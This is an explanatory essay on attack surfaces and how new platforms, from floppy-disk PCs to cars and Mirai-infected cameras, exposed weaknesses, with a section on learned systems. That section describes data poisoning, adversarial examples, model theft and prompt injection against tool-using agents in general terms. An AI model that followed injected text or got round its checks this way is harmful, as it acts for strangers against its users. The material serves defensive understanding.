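# How new computing devices and AI systems give attackers new ways in

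## What an attack surface is, and what changes when a system learns

Computer security is the work of protecting systems and data from people who have no right to read, change or disable them. Much of that work begins with the attack surface, which is all the points where an outsider can send something into a system, take something out or change what it does. The glossary entry *attack surface* from NIST, the US standards institute, places these points on the boundary of a system, one of its components or a whole environment, so the attack surface depends on where one draws the boundary. For example, a camera has an attack surface, and so does the home network it is connected to.

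Take such a camera, mounted above a front door and connected to the internet. It films the porch, sends video to the owner's phone and saves clips on a memory card. It has a web page for its settings and accepts updates from its maker. It also has a remote-login service that the engineers used during development and left on.

### The basic terms, applied to the camera

An attack on the camera breaks at least one of the properties that Krzyzanowski (2025) uses as a framework for computer security in *Introduction to Computer Security*. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see the data, so a stranger who watches the porch through the camera violates it. Integrity means that only someone with authority can change data and systems, so a burglar violates it by replacing last night's clip. Availability means that the system works when its owner needs it, so an attacker violates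 it by flooding the camera with traffic until the video freezes. US law defines information security by the same properties, and the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2011) also include authenticity under integrity. Protecting some properties can mean losing another, as when turning a computer off protects its confidentiality and integrity but makes it unavailable (Krzyzanowski, 2025).

Now suppose that the remote-login service accepts a password that the maker prints in every copy of the manual. That is a vulnerability, a weakness that lets an attacker break one of the security properties, even if every line of code works as its programmer intended. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which handles reports of such weaknesses, lists configuration, design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems among the causes in its *Vulnerability*, along with software defects. NIST's glossary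 entry *vulnerability* collects more than a dozen definitions, one of which covers only errors in software, while others include procedures and internal controls. The broad sense is more useful for systems that learn, because their weaknesses often can't be traced to a faulty line of code.

An attack vector is one route through the attack surface. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard for rating the severity of vulnerabilities, sorts vectors by how close the attacker has to be, and CERT/CC's *Attack Vector* gives the four values. Someone who climbs a ladder and pulls out the camera's memory card uses a physical vector. An attacker uses a local vector by working through an account on the device or by tricking the owner into opening a doctored file. A neighbour within range of the household's Wi-Fi can use an adjacent vector, and anyone who can reach the camera over the internet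 can use a network vector. Remote vectors raise the severity score, on the assumption that more people can use them.

An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability. Brooklyn College's *Information Security* defines it as a tool that misuses one. For the camera, it could be a short script that connects to the login service and enters the printed password. A vulnerability can exist in a product for years before anyone writes an exploit for it. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 regulation on connected products, calls a vulnerability "exploitable" if an adversary could use it effectively under practical conditions, and "actively exploited" if there is reliable evidence that someone has done so without the owner's permission. The Act as adopted requires makers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities from September 2026 and bars them from selling products with known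 exploitable vulnerabilities from December 2027. Its list of "important" products includes home security cameras.

A patch is a change to software that removes a vulnerability. (NIST uses *patching* more broadly, to include changes that only add features and changes to firmware, the software built into a device.) A patch for the camera might make the owner choose a new password at first use. The owner could instead switch off the login service, which would leave the weakness in place but close the vector, so attackers couldn't reach it.

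Whether any of this is worth doing depends on the threat model, a statement of what needs protecting, from whom, and what those people can do. Locking the memory card away makes sense if the threat model includes a burglar, but not if it includes only strangers on the internet. The choice of adversary can also change which defence works. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) gives the example of a message that may change on its way. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, reveals damage from random noise. But a person who alters the message can compute a new checksum to match, so the sender then needs a code that depends on a secret key.

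### Measuring an attack surface

In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, Howard, Pincus and Wing proposed comparing versions of the same system by counting opportunities for attack instead of bugs, because known bugs are a poor guide to the ones nobody has found. Their first measurements, on Windows, were ad hoc. Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007) formally defined the idea and gave a procedure for measuring it in *An Approach to Measuring A System’s Attack Surface*. Manadhata and Wing (2011) published the journal version of the metric in *An Attack Surface Metric*.

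The definition covers three kinds of resource, which are methods, channels and untrusted data items. Methods are named pieces of code that other code can call. A method is an entry point if it receives data from outside the system and an exit point if it sends data out, whether directly or indirectly. For example, if the code behind the camera's login form passes the user's password to a second method for checking, that second method is an entry point too. Channels are means of connecting to the system, such as an open network port. Untrusted data items, such as files, cookies and database records, persist between runs and can be reached by both the system and an outsider. An attacker can send data into the camera without connecting to it by writing to a file that the camera reads later.

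A plain count of these resources would treat them all alike, so the metric weights each one by a ratio:

contribution of a resource = damage potential ÷ effort

Damage potential is the harm an attacker could do by using the resource. A method's damage potential depends on the privilege it runs with, because an attacker who takes over the method gains that privilege. A channel's depends on its protocol, and a data item's depends on its type (for example, a file can carry executable code). Effort is the work of getting the access rights needed to use the resource. The measure of the attack surface is three separate sums, one each for methods, channels and data items.

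Manadhata and colleagues tried this on two open-source mail servers of similar size, Courier and Cyrus. Cyrus had a smaller total for methods and a smaller total for data items (66.50 against 72.13), while Courier had a smaller total for channels (2.25 against 3.25). The metric does not combine the three totals into one score. An administrator who worries most about an intruder gaining control of the host machine should compare the totals for methods and choose Cyrus.

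The camera example uses invented counts and weights that follow the same pattern. The damage value is 5 for full control of the device, 3 for ordinary privilege, and 1 for every channel and file. Effort is 1 where anyone can get in, 3 where a login is required, and 5 where full control is required. Each file counts once.

| Part of the camera | Number | Damage ÷ effort | Service on | Service off |
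|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods of the web login form, ordinary privilege, open to anyone | 2 | 3 ÷ 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Methods for settings and video, ordinary privilege, behind the login | 6 | 3 ÷ 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Methods of the remote-login service, full control, open to anyone | 3 | 5 ÷ 1 | 15 | 0 |
| **Methods, sum** | | | **27** | **12** |
| Channels for the web page and the video stream | 2 | 1 ÷ 1 | 2 | 2 |
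| Channel for remote login | 1 | 1 ÷ 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Channels, sum** | | | **3** | **2** |
| Settings files, full control needed | 4 | 1 ÷ 5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Settings file of the remote-login service, full control needed | 1 | 1 ÷ 5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Update file on the memory card, open to anyone who holds the card | 1 | 1 ÷ 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Data items, sum** | | | **2.0** | **1.8** |

Switching off the remote-login service takes the camera from (27, 3, 2.0) to (12, 2, 1.8). The service accounts for three of the eleven methods but more than half of the methods sum, because those three run with full control and any caller can use them. The practical case for the approach is that the owner gets this reduction without knowing whether the service has a bug. The European Union's Act requires makers to design products to limit attack surfaces, "including external interfaces".

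### What the metric leaves out

The measure does not assess the quality of the code. Manadhata and colleagues state explicitly that a large attack surface does not imply many vulnerabilities. They claim that whatever vulnerabilities exist will take less effort to exploit and do more damage. A patch therefore usually doesn't change the score. If the maker repairs a bug in the camera's login form, the form still accepts data from anyone and still scores 6.

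The measure also excludes attacks in which nobody sends data into the system or receives data through its ordinary exits. The standard example is the side channel, where an attacker learns a secret from a by-product of the computation, such as timing or power use. The measure considers only technical damage, so a camera over a nursery scores the same as one over a car park. The counts in the published examples are underestimates because the researchers had no tool that could find all the indirect entry points automatically, and they found channels and files by watching the programs run, which can miss some.

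The weights are more awkward because whoever uses the metric has to choose them. Manadhata and colleagues tested how much the choice matters on two file-transfer servers, ProFTPD and Wu-FTPD, which have almost the same number of entry and exit points (107 and 109). With privilege levels spaced 2 apart and access levels 17 apart, Wu-FTPD had the larger methods sum, 444.6 against ProFTPD's 349.7. With spacings of 17 and 6, ProFTPD had the larger sum, 1785.3 against 1672.1. For two mail servers, whose counts differ much more, almost any choice gave the same order. The metric is therefore most trustworthy when one system clearly exposes more than the other, but in those cases a simple count would often be enough.

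The camera example has the same difficulty on a small scale. An effort of 3 for methods behind a login is right only if getting a login takes some work. It takes almost none if the maker ships every camera with the same password. Mirai, malware that spread in 2016, got into many cameras by trying factory passwords.

### When part of the system learns

Suppose the maker adds a feature that alerts the owner when a person comes to the door. No programmer can write rules that distinguish every person from every coat on a hook, so the maker trains a learned system, whose behaviour comes from data.

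The maker first collects data, here many thousands of pictures with labels that say whether a person is in them. Training then sets the weights, the numbers that determine how the system turns a picture into an answer. They start out more or less arbitrary. The training program feeds in some pictures, compares the answers with the labels and computes a single number for the error, L. It then moves each weight w a small step in the direction that makes the error smaller:

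w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

The fraction is the rate at which the error changes as that weight changes, and η sets the size of the step. After many repetitions, the weights give good answers on the training pictures and, if training has gone well, on new ones. The maker then copies the weights onto the camera, which takes each video frame as input and outputs a score for how likely the frame is to show a person. The detector follows a rule that nobody wrote and that is hard to work out from the weights.

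An outsider can reach each of these stages. If the maker gathers pictures from the public web, anyone who publishes pictures there may get some of them into the training set, and doing so to change the result is called data poisoning. Training runs on ordinary computers with ordinary vulnerabilities, and often starts from weights that somebody else produced. The finished weights are a file that an intruder can copy or alter. The input is whatever is in front of the lens, so a person can wear certain clothes or carry a printed pattern to make the detector misjudge the scene. An input altered this way is called an adversarial example. The output can also leak information. Lin and colleagues list attacks that steal a model, recover pictures from its training data, or determine whether a particular picture was in the training set.

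All of these attacks still target the familiar security properties. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, sorts attacks on learned systems by whether they cause mistakes (integrity), leak information (confidentiality) or stop the system working (availability). Intent matters here, as it did for the message and its checksum. Lin and colleagues reserve "security" for deliberate attacks, so in their terms a detector that misses a visitor in fog has a safety problem, while one that misses a burglar wearing a jacket patterned to fool it has a security problem.

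The detector fits the metric badly. The camera always took in light from the porch, but until the detector was added, what a picture showed didn't affect what the camera did. Now it determines whether an alarm goes off, and anyone who can walk past has access to this input. Under the metric, the weights would count as one more file that only someone with full control can change, worth 1 ÷ 5. But a stranger who slipped pictures into the training set has influenced the contents of that file without ever having access to the camera. Measuring the finished product misses this because the stranger acted before the product existed.

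Language models are learned systems that work on text. A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives a probability for each token that could come next. A program builds an answer by picking one, adding it to the sequence and running the model again. Training on a very large body of text sets the model's weights, and further training makes it follow instructions. The developer's instructions, the user's question and any document the user wants summarised usually reach the model as one sequence. A prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that the model follows as an instruction.

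An agent is a language model connected to tools. When the model's output calls for an action, such as sending a message or running code, the surrounding program carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. The model then continues from there. An agent that looks after the household's devices might read the owner's mail, check the camera and turn off the alarm. Its attack surface includes any text a stranger can get into its input, and how much damage that text could cause depends on what the tools can do.

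Two claims connect the plain camera with the agent. The first is that each new computing platform, from the personal computer to the connected camera, has given attackers ways in that its makers had not defended. The second is that systems that learn their behaviour from data are open to attacks that ordinary software is not. CSET adds that patches often cannot remove the weaknesses behind these attacks.

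## What successive computing platforms exposed

The first claim is about history, so it has to be tested against cases. For each of six platforms, from the floppy-disk PC to the internet-connected camera, this section describes what new input the platform accepted, which of its makers' assumptions failed, when someone first demonstrated the weakness, when attackers first abused it at scale, and what reduced the problem.

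### Personal computers and floppy disks

Most personal computers of the early 1980s had no network connection, and people carried programs between them on floppy disks. A computer that started up with a disk in its drive ran whatever code was in the disk's first sector. Its makers assumed that this code came from a software company or the owner. They also let every program write to every disk, so a program could copy itself onto the next disk inserted.

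A virus is code that adds itself to other programs and runs when they run. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) mentions one that a student at Texas A&M wrote in early 1982. Fred Cohen wrote another for a security seminar in November 1983 and later formally defined the term. Large-scale abuse came a few years later. Brain, which two brothers in Lahore wrote in 1986, hid in the first sector of floppy disks and reached computers around the world. *Viruses* (Zalud, February 1989) listed personal computers and shared diskettes among the main targets, with mainframes lower on the list.

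Antivirus scanners reduced the problem by comparing files with code from known viruses, but they could catch a new virus only after somebody had analysed it. Floppy disks then went out of use, which closed this route.

### The Morris worm

Unlike the viruses of the 1980s, which needed a person to carry them, a worm runs by itself and sends complete copies of itself to other machines. Researchers at Xerox PARC had built worms to do useful work on their own network and described them in 1982. Robert T. Morris, then a graduate student, released a worm onto the internet on the evening of 2 November 1988.

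The internet then linked about 60,000 computers. Its users were researchers in universities, companies and government, "all seeking to exchange information", as Eichin and Rochlis (1989) put it in *With Microscope and Tweezers*. The machines ran services that answered anyone on the network, and the worm used three of them, which Spafford describes in detail:

- The finger service told callers who was logged in. It copied each request into a space of 512 bytes without checking the length. The worm sent 536 bytes, and the excess overwrote part of the program's memory so that the machine ran the worm's own instructions. This is a buffer overflow.
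- The mail program had a debugging option that let testers put commands where the recipient's address should be. Many vendors and administrators left it switched on, much as the maker of the camera left its remote login on. (The same confusion of data with commands later made SQL injection possible on websites.)
- The remote-login service let users list other machines from which they could log in without a password. The worm read these lists and went where they pointed.

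The worm also guessed passwords. Every user could read the file of scrambled passwords, so the worm could scramble likely words and compare the results with the file. It tried variations on the user's name, then a list of 432 words, then the machine's own dictionary. Some sites reported that this broke more than half of their passwords.

These weaknesses were already known. Experienced programmers knew that the routine behind the finger flaw was dangerous but kept using it, and intruders had often abused the password-free logins. The services were safe enough only if users could be trusted as colleagues, and that assumption failed.

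By the next morning the worm was running on thousands of machines. The US General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, cited a reported figure of up to 6,000, or roughly a tenth of the internet, in *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989). Most of the damage came from the worm infecting the same machines repeatedly. It checked whether a machine already had a copy, but one copy in seven skipped the check, and copies accumulated until machines slowed down or crashed.

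Berkeley programmers sent out a first patch for the mail program before 6 a.m., about thirteen hours after the worm's release. That afternoon, staff at Purdue found that the worm was reinfecting patched machines through the finger service. People at Berkeley and MIT had known for over twelve hours that the mail patch wasn't enough, but hadn't told everyone else. The fixes also travelled over the network that the worm was clogging, and sites that had disconnected for safety didn't get them. A message Spafford sent at 8:18 a.m. reached the University of Maryland at nine that night.

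Volunteers cleared most sites within two days. GAO was more worried about future incidents, because no organisation was responsible for security across the internet, vendors could be slow to repair known flaws, and sites didn't always install the repairs they had. In one later break-in, the intruder used a known flaw that was still open because the site had received the fix but not installed it. The lasting response was a set of emergency centres, including the CERT Coordination Center, to coordinate warnings and patches.

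### Macro viruses

In the 1990s, documents became a way to spread viruses. Microsoft Word let users store small programs called macros inside a document, and it ran some of them automatically when the document was opened. Most people thought of a document as something to read, and the common advice was that only programs could carry viruses.

Concept, which appeared in 1995, showed that a Word document could carry a virus. When someone opened an infected document, its macros copied themselves into the template that Word uses for new documents, and from there into other files. It did no damage, and one of its macros contained only a remark that the point had been proved. It spread widely, partly because Microsoft accidentally shipped it on a CD.

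The Melissa virus, released in March 1999, spread itself by email. Its macro opened the victim's address book in Outlook, Microsoft's mail program, and mailed the infected document to the first fifty addresses, so recipients saw a message from someone they knew. A year later ILOVEYOU did the same with a script file instead of a macro. According to GAO's report on ILOVEYOU, the message usually appeared to come from an acquaintance, and the script then sent itself to everyone in the new victim's address book. Recipients who deleted the message without opening the attachment were safe, so the attack depended on trust between people as much as on the software.

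The remedy took a long time. Word 97 warned users that a document contained macros, but users who wanted to read the document could dismiss the warning. Later versions disabled macros from unknown authors by default, and in 2022, 27 years after Concept, Microsoft began to block macros in files from the internet altogether. Businesses relied on macros for ordinary work, so switching them off was disruptive.

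### Smartphones

A phone accepts messages from anyone who has its number. In July 2015 Joshua Drake of the security company Zimperium announced several flaws in Stagefright, the part of Android that handles audio and video. To have an incoming video ready to play, some messaging apps passed it to Stagefright before the owner opened the message. The programmers had assumed that the size fields inside a video file would be accurate, so a file with false values could cause a buffer overflow and run the sender's code. Zimperium estimated that 950 million phones were vulnerable.

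Google had patches quickly, but for most phones the manufacturer and often the network operator had to adapt and deliver them, and many older models never got them. Google stopped its messaging apps from processing videos automatically, and both Google and Samsung began issuing monthly security updates. Android also places programs at unpredictable positions in memory, which made the flaw harder to exploit reliably.

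The mass attack that many people expected did not come. In 2017 Google's head of Android security said the company still had no confirmed case of an infection through Stagefright. Attackers did use similar flaws against specific people. In 2021 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that spyware had infected a Saudi activist's iPhone through a doctored image file in a message, without the owner tapping anything.

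### Cars

A modern car contains dozens of small computers that control parts such as the engine, brakes, locks and radio. They exchange messages over shared internal networks. In 2010, researchers at the University of Washington and the University of California, San Diego, plugged a device into one of these networks and showed that it could operate the brakes and stop the engine. Critics replied that an attacker who could get inside the car could just as well cut the brake lines.

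The same group then tested whether an attacker had to get inside the car at all. In *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces*, Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues (2011) examined every kind of outside input that a moderately priced sedan accepted. The maker had built between 100,000 and 200,000 of these sedans that year. The researchers extracted the software from the car's computers, looked for flaws and built complete attacks.

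**Mechanics' tools.** Workshops diagnose and reprogram cars with a device that plugs into a port in the car and connects to a laptop, usually over Wi-Fi. Researchers found that one such device did not authenticate connections, so anyone on the workshop's network could use it to reprogram whatever car it was plugged into. A flaw in its settings service also let an intruder take over the device. The researchers wrote a worm that spread from one device to the next and infected every car that a mechanic connected.

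A disc containing a file with a certain name made the car's media player replace its own software, unless the driver pressed the right button in response to a cryptic message. The researchers think the supplier left this feature in without the carmaker knowing. They also altered a song file so that it played normally on a PC but caused a buffer overflow in the car's player, which then sent messages of their choosing to the car's other computers.

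**Bluetooth.** The hands-free phone software contained over twenty calls to a copying routine that doesn't check lengths, and none of the calls was clearly safe. The researchers examined the first one and found they could exploit it from any phone paired with the car. An attacker could use a malicious app on the driver's own phone or secretly pair a new device. Secret pairing was possible because the car answered pairing requests even when nobody had asked it to. Guessing the PIN took about ten hours on average, with the car running. But an attacker could try many cars at once, and the researchers calculated that with a thousand cars leaving a parking garage, the attacker would guess the PIN of one within about a minute.

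The car had a cellular link through which the maker's call centre could phone it and send data as sounds. The component that decoded the sounds accepted messages of up to 1,024 bytes, but the code that received them had room for only about 100. Exploiting this took more than 300 bytes, or about 14 seconds at the speed of the link, and the car ended the call after 12 seconds if the caller had not proved its identity. However, the identity check accepted a wrong answer of the right form for roughly one challenge in 256. The researchers estimated that an attacker would get through after an average of 128 calls, and could then extend the time limit and send the rest of the exploit. They also carried out the attack by playing a recording from an iPod into an office telephone.

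Every one of these attacks ended in control of all the car's computers. They differed in how many cars an attacker could reach, how much work the attack took to develop and what the user might notice:

| Route | Would the user notice? | Scale | Effort to develop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc that replaces the player's software | Yes | Small | Medium |
| Disc with an altered song | Only as a faulty disc | Medium | Medium to high |
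| Workshop device, used over its network | No | Small | Low |
| Workshop device, infected by a worm | No | Spreads by itself | Low |
| Bluetooth, through the driver's phone | No | Large | Low to medium |
| Bluetooth, through secret pairing | No | Small | Low to medium |
| Cellular call | No | Large | Medium to high |

The ratings are the researchers' own judgements. To demonstrate remote control, they made two cars over 1,000 miles apart chime with a single command. They also recorded conversations in the cabin and sent them over the internet, and they unlocked the car's doors and started its engine so that an accomplice could drive it without a key.

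Checkoway and colleagues give two reasons why the car industry was exposed. First, carmakers had never faced attackers of this kind, because cars had not been on a network and anyone near enough to tamper with one could do damage by hand. Second, carmakers buy software by writing a specification and contracting for finished parts, often without seeing the source code. Almost all the flaws were where code from one organisation met code from another, which nobody is well placed to test, even though each supplier can test its own part. In the cellular link, for example, the decoder worked as its supplier intended, but the code connecting it to the rest of the car was faulty.

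The researchers proposed ordinary fixes, such as refusing to pair unless the driver starts the pairing, and using incoming calls only to wake the car so it can call back. PC makers had known about such measures for years. The study's main limit is that it covered a single model, which the researchers did not name, and they couldn't tell how far the attacks would carry over to others.

#### The Jeep recall

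*A Survey of Remote Automotive Attack Surfaces* (Valasek and Miller, 2014) compared 21 vehicles on paper by how many remote inputs each had, how well its internal networks separated those inputs from the brakes and steering, and which physical actions its computers could perform. Valasek and Miller used the attack surface as a proxy for vulnerability, but warned that a car that looked exposed might be well programmed. The 2014 Jeep Cherokee was among the most promising targets because it had a large attack surface and its radio was connected to both internal networks.

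Miller and Valasek also wanted to answer carmakers, who had dismissed their earlier demonstrations because these required physical access, as Miller told Scientific American in *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*. So they bought a Jeep and left it unaltered. In *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, Valasek and Miller (2015) report that they reached its radio over the Sprint cellular network through an open port that accepted commands from anyone. They then reprogrammed a second chip, which could send messages to the rest of the car, and affected the steering and brakes. The attack worked against vehicles anywhere in the United States. It shows that the survey had picked out a weak car, but not that the survey's ranking was right, because they didn't attack the cars that had looked safer.

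FCA US, the American arm of Fiat Chrysler, already knew about the port. According to the company's chronology for the regulator (FCA US, 2015), an outside tester found in January 2014 that the port had been left open by mistake. In July 2014 new cars began leaving the factory with the port closed, but owners of existing cars got no update until 16 July 2015, five days before *Wired* published the story. On 21 July the regulator asked for a safety recall. FCA US maintained that the vulnerability was not legally a defect, but recalled the cars "as an abundance of caution". The recall covered about 1.4 million vehicles (Krisher, 2015).

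The patch made the car refuse incoming connections, but somebody had to install it. On 23 July, Sprint blocked traffic to the port across its network, which stopped long-range attacks on every car at once without any action by the owners. FCA US knew of no attack outside research.

### Connected household devices

The camera in the opening example belongs to a platform with a worse security record. Many real cameras, video recorders and home routers had the same open login service and shared factory password. Their makers assumed that only the owner would log in. In 2012 an anonymous researcher disproved this by using default passwords to log in to about 420,000 devices. The researcher turned them into the Carna botnet, a set of infected machines controlled by one operator, and used it to survey the internet.

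The Mirai botnet appeared on 1 August 2016. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) reconstructs its history from seven months of data. An infected device contacted random internet addresses and looked for a login service. When it found one, it tried ten combinations of username and password from a list of 62. If one worked, the device reported the address to a server, and another program logged in and installed the malware. The malware stayed only in memory, so restarting a device removed it, but another infected device could find that device and infect it again.

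In Mirai's first minute, 834 devices were searching for victims, and after ten minutes 11,000 were. Within 20 hours it had infected 64,500 devices. The number of infected devices then settled between 200,000 and 300,000. It peaked at about 600,000 at the end of November, after someone used the published source code to build a variant that exploited a flaw in home routers.

These figures come from a network telescope, a block of 4.7 million internet addresses that receive almost no legitimate traffic. Mirai searched at random, so some of its traffic landed there. Each connection request carries a 32-bit sequence number that is normally random, but Mirai's author took a shortcut and used the destination address instead. The researchers would have expected about 86 such packets in their data by chance, but they counted 116.2 billion.

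The scans came from 55.4 million addresses, about ninety times the peak size of the botnet. Internet providers keep reassigning addresses, so one camera can appear under many of them. The researchers therefore counted only the devices that were scanning at the start of each hour, which makes the size estimates fairly solid. The evidence on device types is weaker, because the researchers could identify only 31.5% of the responses they collected from infected machines. Most of the identified responses came from routers, cameras and video recorders.

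Mirai's operators used it for distributed denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it stops working. In September 2016, one attack sent 623 gigabits per second to the blog of the security journalist Brian Krebs. In October, another disrupted Dyn, a company that translates web names into addresses, along with Amazon, Netflix and Twitter, which relied on it. Antonakakis and colleagues found that 96% of a sample of devices in the Krebs attack had also been seen searching for other devices to infect. The figure for the Dyn attack was only 71%, so other machines may have taken part. The researchers think the attacker was targeting gaming services that used Dyn.

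By late February 2017 the botnet had shrunk to about 100,000 devices. Much of the decline was in a few networks, such as Telefónica Colombia, which lost 98.5% of its infected devices, so the network operators had probably stepped in. Deutsche Telekom could repair its customers' routers remotely. Most cameras had no such update system, and their owners had no reason to notice anything wrong. Since April 2024 Britain has banned the sale of new consumer devices with shared default passwords, but the ban doesn't fix devices that are already installed.

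Botnets of this kind are now much more powerful. Microsoft reported that Aisuru, a descendant of Mirai made up largely of home routers and cameras, sent 15.72 terabits per second at a single target on 24 October 2025, about 25 times the attack on Krebs. Operators also rent out infected devices as proxies, which make a customer's traffic appear to come from an ordinary home. Fraudsters use these proxies to get past security checks, and companies use them to collect web pages in bulk. In January 2026 Krebs described Kimwolf, a botnet of more than two million devices, many of them cheap television boxes that came with a debugging service open to anyone on the same network. Kimwolf's operators reached these boxes through rented proxies on the same home networks, which let them bypass the routers' protection.

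### The pattern in the cases

| Platform | New input | Assumption that failed | First shown | Abused at scale | What reduced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | Floppy disks | Disks come from trustworthy people | 1982–83 | From 1986 | Scanners, end of the floppy disk |
| Networked machines | Mail, queries and logins from other sites | Users of the network are colleagues | Flaws known before 1988 | 1988 | Patches, response centres |
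| Office documents | Macros | A document is only something to read | 1995 | 1995–2000 | Macros blocked by default |
| Smartphone (Stagefright) | Video in messages | A video file is well formed | 2015 | No confirmed case by 2017 | Monthly updates, no automatic processing |
| Car | Discs, workshop tools, Bluetooth, cellular link | An attacker has to be in the car | 2011 | None known to FCA US by July 2015 | Port closed by network operator and recall |
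| Household devices | Logins from the internet | Only the owner will log in | 2012 | 2016 | Action by network operators, remote updates |

In all six cases, the makers opened a new way into their systems and built those systems as though nobody would use it to do harm. Someone then did so or showed how. Mass abuse followed on four of the platforms, but the Stagefright and Jeep flaws led to no known wave of attacks. The delay between demonstration and abuse also varied too much to support any prediction.

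The six cases also don't prove that every new input gives attackers a way in, because they are all cases in which something went wrong. In their 2014 survey, for example, Valasek and Miller judged the reader that checks the chip in a car key to be an unlikely way to take over a car's computers, because it receives little more than an identification code, from about ten centimetres away.

Most of the weaknesses were old. The Morris worm got into the finger service in 1988 because the service copied input without checking its length, and researchers found the same flaw in a car's Bluetooth software in 2011. Mirai guessed passwords, as the worm had done, but from a shorter list. Programmers already knew how to prevent both weaknesses when they reappeared.

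## Why security comes late to new platforms

If programmers already knew how to prevent these weaknesses, ignorance doesn't explain why the weaknesses kept coming back. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that insecurity owes at least as much to bad economic incentives as to technical failures, and that a company shipping an insecure product is often acting rationally.

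### Anderson's argument

Anderson starts from three features of information technology markets. A product becomes more valuable to each user as others adopt it, as the telephone did. The first copy of a program may cost millions while further copies cost almost nothing, so competing on price alone drives prices towards zero. Users who have bought programs for one product, or learned how it works, find it hard to switch. Such markets tend to end up with one dominant company, so each maker hurries to gather users before its rivals do, a policy Anderson describes as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3".

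The maker of a platform needs other companies to write programs for it. Once developers expected the PC to outsell the Mac, they wrote for the PC first. Customers then bought PCs because more programs ran on them, and the Mac lost most of its markets. Security makes a platform less attractive to developers, because a program that may touch only certain files takes more work to write. Windows 95 and 98 had little security of any kind. Windows NT had access controls, but most programs ran with an administrator's privileges, so the controls often made no difference. Anderson (2012), in *Security Economics*, wrote that Microsoft had to appeal to developers at least as much as to users to beat the Mac and OS/2, IBM's competing system, and that its engineers hadn't been careless.

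When a product is insecure, most of the losses fall on its users, and sometimes on strangers, rather than on its maker. Buyers can't easily reward a safer product either, because they can't recognise one. Anderson borrows an example from the economist George Akerlof, in which a town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers who think the odds are even will offer $2,000, but nobody sells a good car at that price. Once buyers notice, the price drops to $1,000 and only bad cars are on sale. A camera maker that spends money on security likewise can't easily recover it by charging more.

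One can write the argument as an inequality, though Anderson doesn't. A maker will secure a product before launch only if

s × p × L > C + D

Here L is the total loss an attack would cause, p is how much the security work lowers the chance of that attack, and s is the share of the loss that falls on the maker. C is the cost of the work, and D is the profit the maker gives up by launching later. As an invented example, suppose L is $100 million, p is 0.3, s is 5%, C is $2 million and D is $10 million. The work would save the maker an expected $1.5 million (psL) but cost it $12 million (C + D), so the maker ships the product without it. A maker that bore the whole loss would save an expected $30 million and do the work. The case for the work is even stronger for society, because much of D is business that goes to a rival.

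### How well the steps hold

The market features fit the PC, which Anderson had in mind, much better than they fit some other platforms. A security camera doesn't become more useful when the neighbours buy the same model, few people write programs for it, and its owner can replace it in an afternoon. A race to dominate the market therefore can't be the main reason cameras shipped with shared passwords. The better explanation is that buyers couldn't see the weakness and that Mirai's floods of traffic mostly hurt other people. The race explains even less about cars, whose flaws Checkoway and colleagues attribute to a lack of earlier attackers and to code bought from many suppliers.

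It's also not clear that being early wins. WordPerfect was the leading word processor before Microsoft Word overtook it. Anderson admits that he is simplifying, and refers readers to the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, who doubt that markets get stuck with inferior products as easily as such accounts imply. The argument can still hold in a weaker form, since a maker only has to believe that delay is dangerous. But Anderson's evidence for what managers believed is anecdotal. He mentions consultants whose clients wanted as much security as they could get in one week for $10,000.

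The difficulty of switching protects an insecure product from competitors, but it also makes the product harder to fix, as Microsoft found with macros.

The step about who pays has the best evidence, which comes from banking. When an American customer disputed a cash-machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered widespread fraud. American banks had much less fraud, even though they spent less on security. The comparison is useful because the liability rules differed far more than the machines did, but four countries are a small sample, they differ in other ways, and the cash machine was no longer a new platform.

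Losses that fall on strangers are harder to deal with, because the person who could prevent them has almost no reason to. The economist Hal Varian observed that a computer owner might pay $100 for software that protects the machine, but would hardly pay $1 to stop it being used to attack Amazon. Anderson later gave figures for Rustock, a botnet that sent about a third of the world's spam in 2010. Its operators made roughly $3.5 million from it, while the world spent about $1 billion fighting spam. Rustock's share of that spending works out at around $100 for each dollar its operators earned. Varian proposed charging the operators of the networks that the attack traffic comes from, who could then put pressure on their customers. Network operators did much of the work of shrinking Mirai, which suggests that they are able to act.

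### The honeymoon after release

Anderson's argument explains why a maker would release a product before it is secure, but not why attackers leave the product alone long enough for it to win its market. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) gives part of the answer.

Software engineers expect to hear about most bugs soon after a release. Users run into the obvious ones first, programmers fix them, and the reports thin out. If security flaws followed the same course, the first would appear quickly and the gaps between later ones would grow. Clark and colleagues checked this on 700 releases of 38 popular products, including operating systems, browsers and server programs. They used flaws disclosed between January 1999 and January 2008, and counted only those for which somebody had demonstrated a practical exploit. For each release they computed

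honeymoon ratio = days from release to first flaw ÷ days from first flaw to second

If a release's first flaw appears after 90 days and its second appears 60 days later, its ratio is 90 divided by 60, or 1.5. If flaws turned up at random but at a steady rate, the ratio would be above 1 about half the time. Clark and colleagues found that it was above 1 in 431 of the 700 releases, or 62%. The median ratio was 1.54 for all releases and 1.8 for major ones. The first flaw took a median of 110 days to appear, with a range from one day to more than three years.

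| | All releases | Open source | Closed source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median days to first flaw | 110 | 115 | 98 |
| Median honeymoon ratio | 1.54 | 1.23 | 1.48 |
| First flaws that also affected earlier versions | 77% | 83% | 59% |
| First flaws already public when the release came out | 21% | 18% | 34% |
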